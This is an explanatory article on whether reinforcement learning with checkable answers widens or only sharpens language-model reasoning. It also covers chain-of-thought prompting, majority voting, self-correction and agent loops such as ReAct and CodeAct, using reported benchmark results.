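Between steps 150 and 450, single-attempt accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on new ones, while pass@256 on the new problems fell by more than 4 points. At 128 prompts per step, 450 steps make about 29 passes through the 2,000 problems, whereas DeepSeek made 1.6 passes through its training questions for R1-Zero. Some of the narrowing may therefore come from training repeatedly on a small set of problems, rather than from RLVR itself.

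Yue and colleagues claim that base models consistently surpass trained ones at large k on all benchmarks, which is stronger than their data allow. When they trained the same 7B model with six different algorithms, all six versions scored slightly above the base model on MATH500 at k = 256 (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). On the new Omni-MATH problems, three of the six matched or narrowly beat it. A fairer summary is that training adds few or no problems to those a model can solve, and often loses some. All six algorithms also left a gap of more than 40 points between the trained model's pass@1 and the base model's pass@256 on the Omni-MATH problems, so none of the trained models came close to reliably solving everything the base model could solve in 256 attempts.

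Distillation, which trains a model on long solutions written by a stronger one, gave a different result. DeepSeek had distilled R1 into Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the distilled model scored well above that base model at every k. This makes sense because the teacher's solutions can contain steps that the student would almost never sample, whereas GRPO can reinforce only what the student writes itself. However, much of the teacher's own reasoning ability came from reinforcement learning, so the comparison shows what a small model can gain from a large one but doesn't settle how the large one learned to reason.

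### Borrowing the trained model's choices

Zhang and colleagues recovered 35% of the gain from reinforcement learning by forcing responses to begin with the word "Alright". They also traced where the rest of the gain comes from. Their program ran the base and trained models on the same text as it was generated and compared each model's most likely next token. When the two tokens matched, the program sampled from the base model; otherwise, it used the trained model's most likely token.

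The trained model ended up supplying about 4% of the tokens, and the base model's AIME score rose from 10.00% to 18.44%, which is 90.5% of the gain needed to match the trained model's 19.32%. But the responses averaged 6,217 tokens, almost twice the length of the base model's own, so the trained model still chose around 250 tokens per response, and each choice affected everything the base model wrote afterwards.

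Few of the borrowed tokens look like reasoning tricks. Zhang and colleagues sorted them for 19 problems that the base model had failed 16 times but the combination solved. Three-quarters were ordinary content words, and less than 3% were opening and pause words such as "Alright" and "Wait". Forcing "Wait" by a fixed rule cut the base model's score to 4.5%. The score was 14.7% when the response opened with "Alright" and the base model's own most likely token was used at the points of disagreement. Most of the benefit therefore depended on the trained model's choice of token in that context.

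A separate run with many more attempts tested coverage, the share of problems a model can solve within a large number of attempts.

| Method | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3 | 31.0 | 61.6 |
| Trained model | 19.8 | 39.4 | 61.4 |
| Base model with borrowed tokens | 19.0 | 41.7 | 67.5 |

The trained model's lead over the base model vanished at 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would expect. The combination beat the trained model by more than chance would explain, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. Each of the combination's attempts also runs two models, so the comparison matches the number of attempts but not the amount of computation. Zhang and colleagues ruled out the simple explanation that the gain came from mixing whole responses from the two models. When they chose one model for each response, using the trained model for 92%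 of them, the mixture solved only 61.5% of the problems.

This result complicates the idea that RLVR increases accuracy but reduces variety. The trained model has useful preferences that are partly hidden by its narrow range of responses. The result doesn't show that training created those preferences from nothing, since the base model may have already ranked the same tokens a close second.

### Is it only sharpening?

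If RLVR just makes likely answers likelier, it should be possible to get the same result without training. Power sampling tries to do this by drawing whole responses in proportion to their base-model probability raised to a power, here 4. For Roger's one-token answers, where "11" had 67% and "7" had 24%, the fourth power would give "11" 98% and "7" less than 2%. Sharpening makes a model give the answer it already tends towards more consistently, whether that answer is right or wrong. With long responses, power sampling favours solutions that are probable as a whole, which can differ from those produced by choosing the likeliest token each time. The software has to approximate this by repeatedly rewriting parts of a draft.

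Zhang and colleagues found that power sampling raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 71.1% to 73.5% on MATH-500, while reinforcement learning raised it to 84.4%. On AIME 2025, power sampling scored 13.8%, barely above the 13.3% from greedy decoding, and on AIME 2024 it scored below greedy decoding. It also increased the share of AIME responses that never reached a final answer from 12% to 22%. Earlier work had reported power sampling results close to GRPO's on MATH-500, so the settings and the length limit may matter. Even so, this form of sharpening couldn't fully reproduce the effect of RLVR in these experiments.

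On the other side, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that some Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the reward had little or no connection with correctness. Zhang and colleagues cite it among the studies that favour elicitation. A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so any gains from it must have come from habits the models already had. Much of the research on RLVR, including most of the experiments described here, uses Qwen models. A rise in a Qwen model's maths score is therefore weak evidence that checking the answers taught it anything, unless the researchers also try a meaningless reward.

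### When training widens coverage

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that reinforcement learning sometimes raised coverage and sometimes lowered it. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model that had already had some post-training, on 48,000 maths problems. Most often, especially in mathematics, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell. But on BoxNet, a planning task that Qwen rarely solved before training, Qwen's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Gemma's pass@1024 on the same task also rose, although its pass@1 fell. On CodeContests, a set of programming problems, adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training data reversed the direction of the change in coverage.

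Training can raise coverage, the share of problems a model solves within a given number of attempts, even at 1,024 attempts, without giving the model a new ability. If training raises the success rate on a problem from 0.05% to 0.2%, the chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts goes from 40% to 87%. Cheng and colleagues prove a general version of this in a simplified model that first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Training there changes only how often the model picks each existing strategy, but coverage still grows when training favours a rare strategy that works, and shrinks when training suppresses one that some problems need.

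They also compared the strategies in real solutions, using a language model to sort 16 responses from each model to each of 240 questions. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training, but 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy absent from the base model's 16. For one programming question, every base response compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the 16 trained responses used binary search, which repeatedly halves the range being searched. The base model surely knew binary search, since it used it on another question, so training seems to have changed when the model uses it. Sixteen responses are also too few to show that the base model would never have used it on this question.

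### Lucky guesses and longer training

Lucky guesses could explain the crossing curves. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniform random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. A high pass@1024 on AIME is therefore poor evidence of reasoning unless someone reads the solutions.

To check whether correct answers came from valid reasoning, Yue and colleagues took the GSM8K problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts and read every chain of thought that had led to a correct answer. The base model and the trained model each had 25 such problems. At least one chain was valid for 24 of the base model's problems and 23 of the trained model's. On AIME 2024, after removing problems that the model could sometimes guess without reasoning, they found valid solutions for 5 of 6 hard problems from the base model and 4 of 6 from the trained one. These samples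 are small, but the code results support them, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Guessing probably inflates the AIME curves without explaining the whole pattern. The objection remains unresolved, though. Cheng and colleagues report that Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed that judging the reasoning as well as the answer can change which model has the wider coverage.

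*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) is the main reply from supporters of longer training. By Cheng and colleagues' summary, prolonged reinforcement learning broadened coverage, with the largest gains on tasks where the base model started out weak. That agrees with Cheng and colleagues' own BoxNet result. It seems to contradict the Omni-MATH runs, in which longer training narrowed coverage, but those stopped at 450 steps and reused the same 2,000 competition problems. ProRL trained for roughly 2,100 steps, judging by a later comparison from Meta. Training time probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because a model has more to gain on tasks it rarely solves than on ones where 256 attempts already find most of the answers.

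### Why reliability is worth having

Even if RLVR only made existing solutions more frequent, that could change what people can do with a model. In the two-problem example, the base model takes 20 attempts on average to solve the first problem, and the trained model takes 1.1. Someone or something must also recognise the right answer among the base model's wrong ones. This is easy for a maths test with an answer key, but it may take most of the effort for a legal question or a new proof. Majority voting doesn't help when a model is right 5% of the time and makes one particular mistake more often than that. Yue and colleagues call RLVR "highly useful in practice" for this reason in their conference talk on their paper.

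Whether training has extended what a model can do depends on the length of the task as well as the number of attempts, because reliability compounds over steps. If a task has ten steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right half the time finishes one task in 1,024, while a model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 60%. The first model could already do every step, so on a test of single steps the improvement would count as elicitation. On a test of whole tasks with 100 attempts allowed, it would look like a new ability, because the first model would usually fail all 100. These invented numbers assume that errors are independent and that the model can't go back and fix them, but the basic point holds without those assumptions.

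### How far the small studies reach

The most careful comparisons of models before and after RLVR are small by the standards of leading laboratories. Yue and colleagues' 450-step run produced about 460,000 responses of up to 8,192 tokens each. R1-Zero, a far larger model, produced about 5.3 million during training, with a limit of 32,768 tokens that was later doubled. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. It also reports that OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar increase between Grok-3 and Grok-4.

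Yue and colleagues also ran a preliminary check on a stronger system, Mistral's Magistral-medium, which they describe as near the frontier in reasoning. In their talk they reported that the conclusion held there too, but they limited their overall claim to current RLVR in the open-source community. OpenAI hasn't released the base models behind o1 and o3, so outside researchers can't draw the same curves for them. A result from a 7B model trained for a few hundred steps may not carry over to systems with vastly more training, but scale may not remove the limit either, since GRPO gets no signal from a problem with no successful attempts, even in a large run.

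### How gains grow with computing

Khatri and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find out how performance rises as training continues. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the average pass rate on held-out problems:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

C is the compute used so far, and R₀ is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. If a model starts at 30% with a ceiling of 60%, B at 1 and C_mid at 10,000 GPU-hours, doubling the compute from 10,000 to 20,000 GPU-hours raises the pass rate from 45% to 50%. Doubling it from 100,000 to 200,000 adds only 1.3 percentage points.

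The curve, fitted to the first 50,000 hours of training an 8B model, closely predicted the next 50,000. The ceiling depended on the training method. Calculating the network's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Many other popular adjustments changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling but had little effect on the ceiling itself. A plateau in one laboratory's training may therefore come from a flaw in the method rather than a limit of the base model.

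The size of the pretrained network also matters. A larger Meta model matched the 8B model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). Reinforcement learning can substitute for a bigger network to some extent, but a bigger network also gains more from it. Reinforcement learning may not always use less compute than pretraining. Scaling up R1-Zero's reinforcement learning 27 times would take as much compute as the pretraining did.

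Other developers report a simpler pattern, in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Cheng and colleagues cite Meta's Muse Spark model, whose training scores rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. This pattern can't continue forever, because accuracy can't exceed 100%, but over a limited range the straight line and the S-curve are almost indistinguishable. Cheng and colleagues fitted both to the first 200 steps of their Qwen runs, then trained to step 350, using nearly twice the compute. The run on maths alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on maths and code levelled off as the S-curve predicts. Forecasts held up well for maths tests but were less reliable for coding and planning.

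Khatri and colleagues drew their held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems and measured average success over 16 attempts. Their curve therefore describes how quickly a model becomes reliable at a familiar kind of problem. A pass@256 curve from an equally long run would be more direct evidence of whether extra training lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before.

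## Prompting a model to reason in steps

Before developers trained models to write out their reasoning, users got them to do it by asking in the prompt. The simplest methods call the model once, and the most elaborate call it hundreds of times. Any gain must come from the contents of the context window and from how a program uses the model's answers.

| Method | What goes in besides the question | What comes out | Calls per question |
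|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | Solved problems with their steps | Steps, then an answer | 1 |
| "Let's think step by step" | That sentence | Steps, then an answer | 1 or 2 |
| Majority vote (self-consistency) | Nothing new, as the program repeats one prompt | The most common answer | One per vote, 40 in the original study |
| Easier sub-questions first (least-to-most) | A request to split the problem | An answer to each part, then to the whole | 1, plus one per sub-question |
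| Tree search (tree of thoughts) | Requests to propose and rate next steps | The most promising solution found | Often hundreds |
| Critique and revision (self-refinement) | The model's own draft | A revised answer | 1, plus 2 per round |

### Worked examples, then a single sentence

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight solved word problems before each new question. Prompts with examples were already common, but those examples gave only the answers, so Wei and colleagues added the steps. One example was a shorter version of the Roger problem, without the gift. On the school word problems in GSM8K, PaLM (a Google model with 540 billion parameters) scored 17.9% when the examples gave only answers and 56.9% when they included the steps.

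The method worked only on models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly. The team read 50 correct solutions from another large model, LaMDA, and found sound reasoning in 48 of them. Of 50 wrong solutions, 23 were almost right, with an arithmetic error or one missing step.

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples and started the model's answer with "Let's think step by step". They called the model twice, first to generate the reasoning and then, with that reasoning added to the prompt, to get the final answer. This raised the GSM8K accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model, from 10.4% to 40.7%. Eight examples without steps raised it to 15.6%, and eight with steps to 48.7%, so most of the benefit came from the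 steps rather than the examples.

The sentence didn't help everywhere. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions that need little calculation, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. On StrategyQA, an apparent rise from 12.7% to 54.8% came from the formatting of answers, not better reasoning. Its questions are yes-or-no, so guessing should get about half right, and a score of 12.7% means that most of the answers weren't usable. With a plainer request for the answer, the model scored 54.3% without the sentence and 52.3% with it.

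### Why written steps help

Most language models are transformers, networks in which each layer needs the output of the one below. The fixed number of layers limits how many operations the model can do one after another before it emits a token. The new token then enters the bottom layer, so a 60-layer model that writes 100 tokens can do up to 6,000 layers of work in sequence, against 60 for an immediate answer. But only the written token carries a result from the top layer back to the bottom, and one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 holds at most 17 bits, so the model has to put its useful intermediate results into words.

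Wei and colleagues tested whether extra length alone would improve answers by having models write a row of dots before answering, one for each character in the equation needed to solve the problem. The models did about as well as they did with no steps. The argument above predicts this, because dots don't record intermediate results and so don't lengthen the chain of dependent operations. Putting the reasoning after the answer didn't help either, which is evidence against the idea that steps help only by activating relevant knowledge.

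In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal studied how the problems a transformer can solve depend on the number of steps it may write for an input of length n. With no steps, it can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve however long the input. Allowing a number of steps proportional to log n adds little. With a number proportional to n, the model can imitate any finite-state machine, a device that reads symbols one at a time and moves between a fixed set of states. If the number of steps can grow as any polynomial in n, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

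Li, Liu, Zhou and Ma proved a related result in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) for networks that calculate with only a fixed number of bits. Such a model can solve an even narrower class of problems without steps, but with T steps it can solve anything that a Boolean circuit with T gates can.

Suppose someone repeatedly swaps pairs among five cups, and a model has to say where each cup ends up. If TC⁰ is as limited as most theorists believe, no transformer can do this in a single pass for arbitrarily long lists of swaps. But a model that writes down the order of the cups after each swap only has to make one easy change at a time.

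These theorems address whether parameters that solve a problem exist. They don't guarantee that training will find those parameters or that a prompt will trigger the right procedure. Wei's smaller models had just as much room to write steps, but the steps they wrote made no sense. The theorems also describe what happens as problems grow without limit, so they can't explain why a particular model fails on a three-step problem.

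Reasoning in steps is also most useful when a model already knows a procedure but needs intermediate steps to carry it out. *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (2023) tested chain-of-thought prompts on puzzles where the solver has to infer a hidden rule from a pattern. The prompts gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 no overall gain, and every model did worse with them on one multiple-choice set. Those models are old, so the result may not apply to current ones, but it is consistent with the idea that steps help a model follow a rule more than discover one.

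### Taking a vote

A longer solution gives a model more chances to make a mistake. To address this, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 solutions to each question and took the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. This raised PaLM's score on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. They hypothesized that sound solutions tend to reach the same answer, while mistaken ones reach different answers. Weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to its solution did no better than simple counting, at 74.1%.

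The arithmetic is easiest with two possible answers. If each independent attempt is right with probability p, the chance that at least three of five are right is

$$P = \binom{5}{3}p^3(1-p)^2 + \binom{5}{4}p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

At p = 0.6 the three terms are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, so the vote is right 68% of the time. At p = 0.4 they are 0.230, 0.077 and 0.010, so it is right only 32% of the time. With 101 votes the figures become about 98% and 2%, because voting amplifies whichever answer the model already favours.

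A model's average score doesn't tell you whether majority voting will help. A model might average 60% on a test because it has a 90% chance of answering each question in one half correctly and a 30% chance in the other half. Taking the majority of five answers raises accuracy to 99% on the first half but lowers it to 16% on the second, so the average falls to just under 58%. A model with a 60% chance on every question would gain eight points.

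With more than two possible answers, the right one can win a vote without a majority. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that if a model is right 30% of the time, the right answer can still win every large vote, provided no single wrong answer reaches 30%. This probably explains why voting helped even the weakest model that Wang and colleagues tried, raising its GSM8K score from 4.1% to 7.3%. Voting hurts in the one-token version of Roger's problem. The model gives "7" 24% of the time but "11" 67% of the time, and a vote among five answers (with ties broken at random) reduces its chance of being right to 14%.

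*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured how often this happens on GPQA Diamond, a hard test of 198 science questions with four options each. Bahuguna drew 64 answers to each question from two small models that had no special training in reasoning.

| Model | Accuracy with one answer | Accuracy with 64 votes | Questions on which voting lowered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.2% | 36.9% | 56.6% |
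| Llama-3-8B | 27.3% | 31.3% | 65.7% |

The averages rose slightly because gains of up to 66 or 70 points on a few questions outweighed smaller losses on most of the others. Qwen is the better example because Llama started barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

Voting could be limited to questions where it will help, but the program has to recognise them without knowing the answers. Bahuguna tried using agreement among the first eight answers to choose the questions, and accuracy was within 0.2 points of that from voting on every question. Even in the group of questions with the most agreement, Qwen's most common answer was right just 52.5% of the time.

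### Votes from models that reason

Reasoning improves a model's individual answers but also makes its mistakes more alike. Althoubi (2026) showed this in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, using Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. Extended reasoning can be switched on and off in these models without changing their parameters, so training can't account for the difference. Althoubi sampled eight answers to each question on five tests and calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match. If a model gives four wrong answers to a question, three of them "11" and one "3", that chance is 50%.

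It was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. For the 32B model on MATH-500, for instance, it rose from 30% to 49%, while the number of distinct answers across the test fell from 542 to 334. The pattern held when Althoubi looked only at questions that each mode had got wrong at least twice, so harder leftover questions can't be the whole explanation.

On MATH-500, voting over eight answers instead of taking one closed about a quarter of the gap between the starting score and 100%, both for the four reasoning models in the study and for the four others. The reasoning models gained only 1.1 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for the others, because they started much closer to 100%. On the other tests, the reasoning models closed 16% of the gap and the others 9%. Reasoning models' errors are harder to outvote, which should make voting less useful, but these models are usually wrong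 on fewer questions. With reasoning on, Qwen3 got fewer than half its attempts right on an average of 13.6% of questions, compared with 36.9% with reasoning off.

The smaller raw gains reported for newer models don't prove that voting has stopped working. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found that gains levelled off early and in some settings reversed with many samples. Much of the levelling off is to be expected in models that already answer most questions correctly. The study advises saving voting for hard problems, but this advice is hard to follow because the most common answer is also most likely to be wrong on those problems.

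Althoubi also tested seven ways of weighting votes by signs of confidence, such as token probabilities, across all eight models and five tests. None of the 280 combinations reliably beat a simple vote count.

### Sub-questions and search

A program can also have the model solve a problem in parts, rather than solve the whole problem several times and vote on the answer. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Zhou and colleagues first asked the model to break a problem into easier questions, then had it answer them in order, adding each answer to the prompt for the next. For Roger's problem, the questions might be how many balls the boxes hold, how many he has after buying them and how many remain after the gift. That takes four calls, one to split the problem and three to answer the questions.

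Least-to-most prompting was meant to help models use easy examples to solve harder problems. It was tested on SCAN, an artificial language in which the model turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. When the test commands were longer than the examples, chain-of-thought prompting reached 16% accuracy and least-to-most prompting reached at least 99%. But SCAN commands split cleanly into parts, and the examples showed the model how to split them. When nobody knows how to split a problem, the first call, which has to split it, is the hard part, and a bad split leads to errors in all the later steps.

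Both methods follow a plan to the end, whereas tree search lets a program abandon one partway. In *Tree of Thoughts* (2023), Yao and colleagues tested tree search on the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by basic arithmetic to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, the program asks the model for possible first moves. One is 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. The model then rates each set of remaining numbers as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and the program drops the sets with poor ratings and tries further moves from the rest. From 4, 4 and 10, the moves 10 − 4 = 6 and 4 × 6 = 24 finish the game.

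GPT-4 with a chain-of-thought prompt solved only 4% of 100 fairly hard games, a figure that *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (2023) cites to show how difficult the game is for a language model. Tree search solved 74% but used far more computation. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the search at about 70 partial solutions per game, with four calls for each, or about 280 calls. A fairer comparison is therefore with a model that gets many attempts. When Yao and colleagues allowed 100 chains of thought per game and counted a game as solved if any of them worked, the rate was 49%. Tree search still solved more games, so the ratings added something beyond the benefit of repeated attempts.

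Its implications for general reasoning are less clear. The researchers chose the size of a step, the way to record what remained and the rule for discarding moves. Those choices are large hints, and they are nearly enough to solve a game this small. There are 36 possible first moves, at most 18 second moves and at most 6 third moves, so a conventional program could check all the sequences, at most 3,888, in a fraction of a second. For a problem such as drafting a contract or finding a proof, it is much harder to define a partial solution, and harder still to rate one. If the model's ratings are inaccurate, the program may discard a path that would have worked.

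### Asking the model to check itself

The last method asks the model to rate a finished answer. In *Self-Refine* (2023), Madaan and colleagues had one model write a draft, criticise it and revise it, repeating the cycle if necessary. This helped most with open-ended writing tasks, where a reader can easily say what is missing from a draft, and barely helped with mathematics.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) reported that, without outside feedback, the models tested often did worse on reasoning questions after reviewing their answers. Some earlier successes with self-correction had depended on researchers using the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. This prevents the model from changing a correct answer to a wrong one, but the correct answers aren't available in ordinary use.

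Having a model review its answers can lower its accuracy, even if it corrects wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoils right ones. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. On review, it corrects a quarter of its 20 wrong answers, gaining 5, and spoils a tenth of its 80 right ones, losing 8, so its score falls to 77. The more accurate the first answers are, the higher the ratio between the two rates must be to break even. At 80% accuracy, the model must correct wrong answers at four times the rate at which it spoils right ones. At 95%, it must do so at nineteen times the rate.

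In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) tested three open reasoning models on 150 recent competition problems. A majority vote over 16 responses was right 78.4% of the time. Eight further responses could then overrule the vote if enough of them agreed on a different answer. When those eight came from more reasoning by the same model, they seldom overruled the vote if five or six had to agree, and never did if seven or eight had to.

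This gives some idea of what has changed since 2023, though it isn't quite a test of self-criticism. A second look by these models did little harm or good. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers may be part of the reason, since it rewards a model for catching its mistakes before it answers, as R1-Zero learned to do. The model tends to repeat the errors it doesn't catch. In 57% of the cases where the vote was wrong, none of the 16 responses contained the right answer, so even a perfect judge choosing among them couldn't have found it.

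Ma and Zhang got better results when they had the same models write code for each problem, ran the code and applied the same rule to the outputs. With a threshold of five, this corrected 2.81 answers per 100 and changed 0.67 from right to wrong. With a threshold of six, it corrected 2.59 and made none wrong. Running code provides something closer to outside feedback, because the computer does the arithmetic exactly, but it doesn't check whether the code describes the right problem. The gain may also have come partly from the models using a different method when they wrote code, and the experiment doesn't separate that effect from the effect of running the code.

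Adding a second model as a reviewer improved the weakest of the three models, but eight votes from the stronger reviewer alone were more accurate than the combination and used 16 fewer responses.

### What asking still adds

*The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a 2025 report by Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School, found that asking ordinary chat models to reason in steps improved their average performance slightly but sometimes caused errors on questions they would otherwise have got right. Models trained to reason improved little if at all, and took longer to answer.

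In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three models from 2024 on GSM8K, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One of them, Mathstral, had special training in mathematics. The table adds the 2022 figures from Kojima and colleagues for comparison.

| Model | No request for steps | "Let's think step by step" | Best result with dataset or hand-written examples |
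|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 (2022) | 10.4 | 40.7 | 48.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 |
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 |

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised scores by 30 points in 2022, but by only a little over 2 for the two stronger recent models. Worked examples, once the better method, lowered Mathstral's score by almost 10 points. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that examples distract a capable model by making it copy someone else's style. In support of this, Mathstral scored 83.6% when the examples were its own correct solutions, about the same as with no examples. Examples hurt Qwen less than they claim. They report its best score with dataset examples as 83.4%, but one variant in their results reached 87.6%, only a point below the score without examples.

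Formatting caused some of the largest differences. Given one worked example, Qwen scored 3.0% when the grading program looked for the answer in the dataset's own notation, and 86.9% when a second prompt asked the model to state its final number. Someone who saw only the first score could conclude that the model couldn't do school arithmetic.

In 2022 the comparison prompt pushed the model to answer at once, so the experiment compared writing steps with writing none. Pushkin and colleagues didn't restrict how the models responded, and the stronger ones wrote out steps anyway, so their experiment measured only the effect of asking for steps. The drop from 30 points to 2 therefore doesn't mean that writing steps has become nearly worthless. Even the 2.3-point gain from asking is a fifth of the errors that Qwen had left to fix, and GSM8K is now too easy for these models to show a large gain.

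Althoubi's comparison of Qwen3 with reasoning switched on and off comes closer to measuring the effect of the steps. Turning reasoning on cut the share of questions the model usually got wrong by almost two-thirds, with no change in its parameters. The full effect may be larger, because the model can still write out brief working before its answer when reasoning is off.

Current reasoning models still seem to need intermediate steps, but users have little to gain from asking for them because training seems to have made the models produce them unprompted. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) traces the same progression, from a prompt that elicited intermediate steps, to models such as o1 whose developers trained them to produce long reasoning, to the switch in Qwen3. With a base model, the opening words can still matter a great deal, as the "Alright" experiment showed, and a program that makes many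 calls still needs prompts to specify which part of the job each call is for.

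## Programs that chain many model calls

Least-to-most prompting and tree search call a model many times, but the researcher fixes the pattern of calls in advance. Most current scaffolds let the model choose each action, such as searching the web or running code, based on the result of the last one. Guo, Hao and colleagues treat this feedback as the defining feature of an agent in their survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026). Unlike a fixed script, an agent can change course when something unexpected happens.

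### The basic loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works.

1. The program builds a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, details such as the current folder, and the user's request.
2. It sends the prompt to the model through an API, an interface that lets one program use another over a network.
3. It parses the reply, which contains either a message for the user or a structured request for a tool, such as a command that runs the test.
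4. If the reply requests a tool, the program runs it, appends the request and the output to the prompt, and returns to step 2.
5. If the reply contains only a message, the program shows it to the user and stops.

The loop ends when the model stops requesting tools, so a model that announces success too early also ends the run too early.

The model keeps no memory between calls, so each prompt has to repeat the history. If the first prompt has 10,000 tokens and each round adds 2,000, the hundredth prompt has 208,000, and the hundred prompts together contain nearly 11 million. OpenAI's servers can reuse their earlier work on the unchanged beginning of a prompt, which saves most of the repeated computation, but the history still takes up space in the context window. When the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, a step called compaction.

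### Thinking between actions

The loop of thinking, acting and reading the result predates current products. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) gave PaLM a few handwritten examples of it, with a short thought before each action and the result after. To answer questions that required facts from several Wikipedia pages, the model could search for a page, look up a phrase on it or give a final answer. A thought might be "I need to search x, find y, then find z".

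Adding thoughts to actions raised the model's score slightly on HotpotQA, a set of such questions, from 25.7% to 27.4%. But a chain of thought without access to Wikipedia scored 29.4%, and a majority vote over 21 chains scored 33.4%. The best result, 35.1%, came from using ReAct first and falling back on the vote when ReAct failed to reach an answer.

Yao and colleagues read 50 failures each from ReAct and a plain chain of thought. Looking things up, as ReAct does, had made the model's facts more reliable but its reasoning less reliable. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the plain chain's failures and none of ReAct's, but faulty reasoning caused 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% of the plain chain's. With ReAct, the model often got stuck repeating the same thought and action.

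ReAct did much better on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, where it beat earlier systems trained on many examples by 34 percentage points. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later attributed success on tasks like these to how closely the examples in the prompt resembled the task, not to the alternation of thoughts and actions or the content of the thoughts. The person who wrote the examples had apparently done some of the planning, and changes as small as swapping in synonyms could hurt performance.

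### Code, sub-agents and recursion

In the simplest agents, each action is one request to one tool. To compare prices at 50 shops, such an agent makes 50 requests, and all 50 results go into its prompt. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024) proposed CodeAct, in which the model writes a short Python program as its action. One program can loop over the shops, keep the prices in a variable and print only the lowest. CodeAct raised success rates by up to 20 percentage points over other action formats and required up to 30% fewer actions.

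An agent can also hand part of a task to a sub-agent, a separate run of a model with its own context window. The sub-agent might read 40 files and return one paragraph, so the main agent's prompt grows by only that paragraph. But if the main agent has to write out each assignment, it can realistically delegate only a few.

Recursive language models combine the two ideas by letting the model's code call a model. *Interactive and Expressive Code-Augmented Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) had already let one code session open others for sub-tasks. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) applied the idea to very long inputs. Its scaffold stores the user's input as a variable in a running Python session and tells the model only how long the input is, how it begins and how to access the rest. The model writes code to inspect the text, split it and call a model on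 the pieces. The scaffold adds only the beginning of the code's printed output to the prompt. The run ends when the code assigns a value to a variable reserved for the final answer.

Suppose the input lists thousands of questions and the user wants to know how many are about a place. Keyword search can't answer this reliably, because a search for "where" would miss "What city hosted the games?" The model can instead write a loop that sends the questions to a second model for labelling in batches of 50. Ordinary code can then count the labels exactly.

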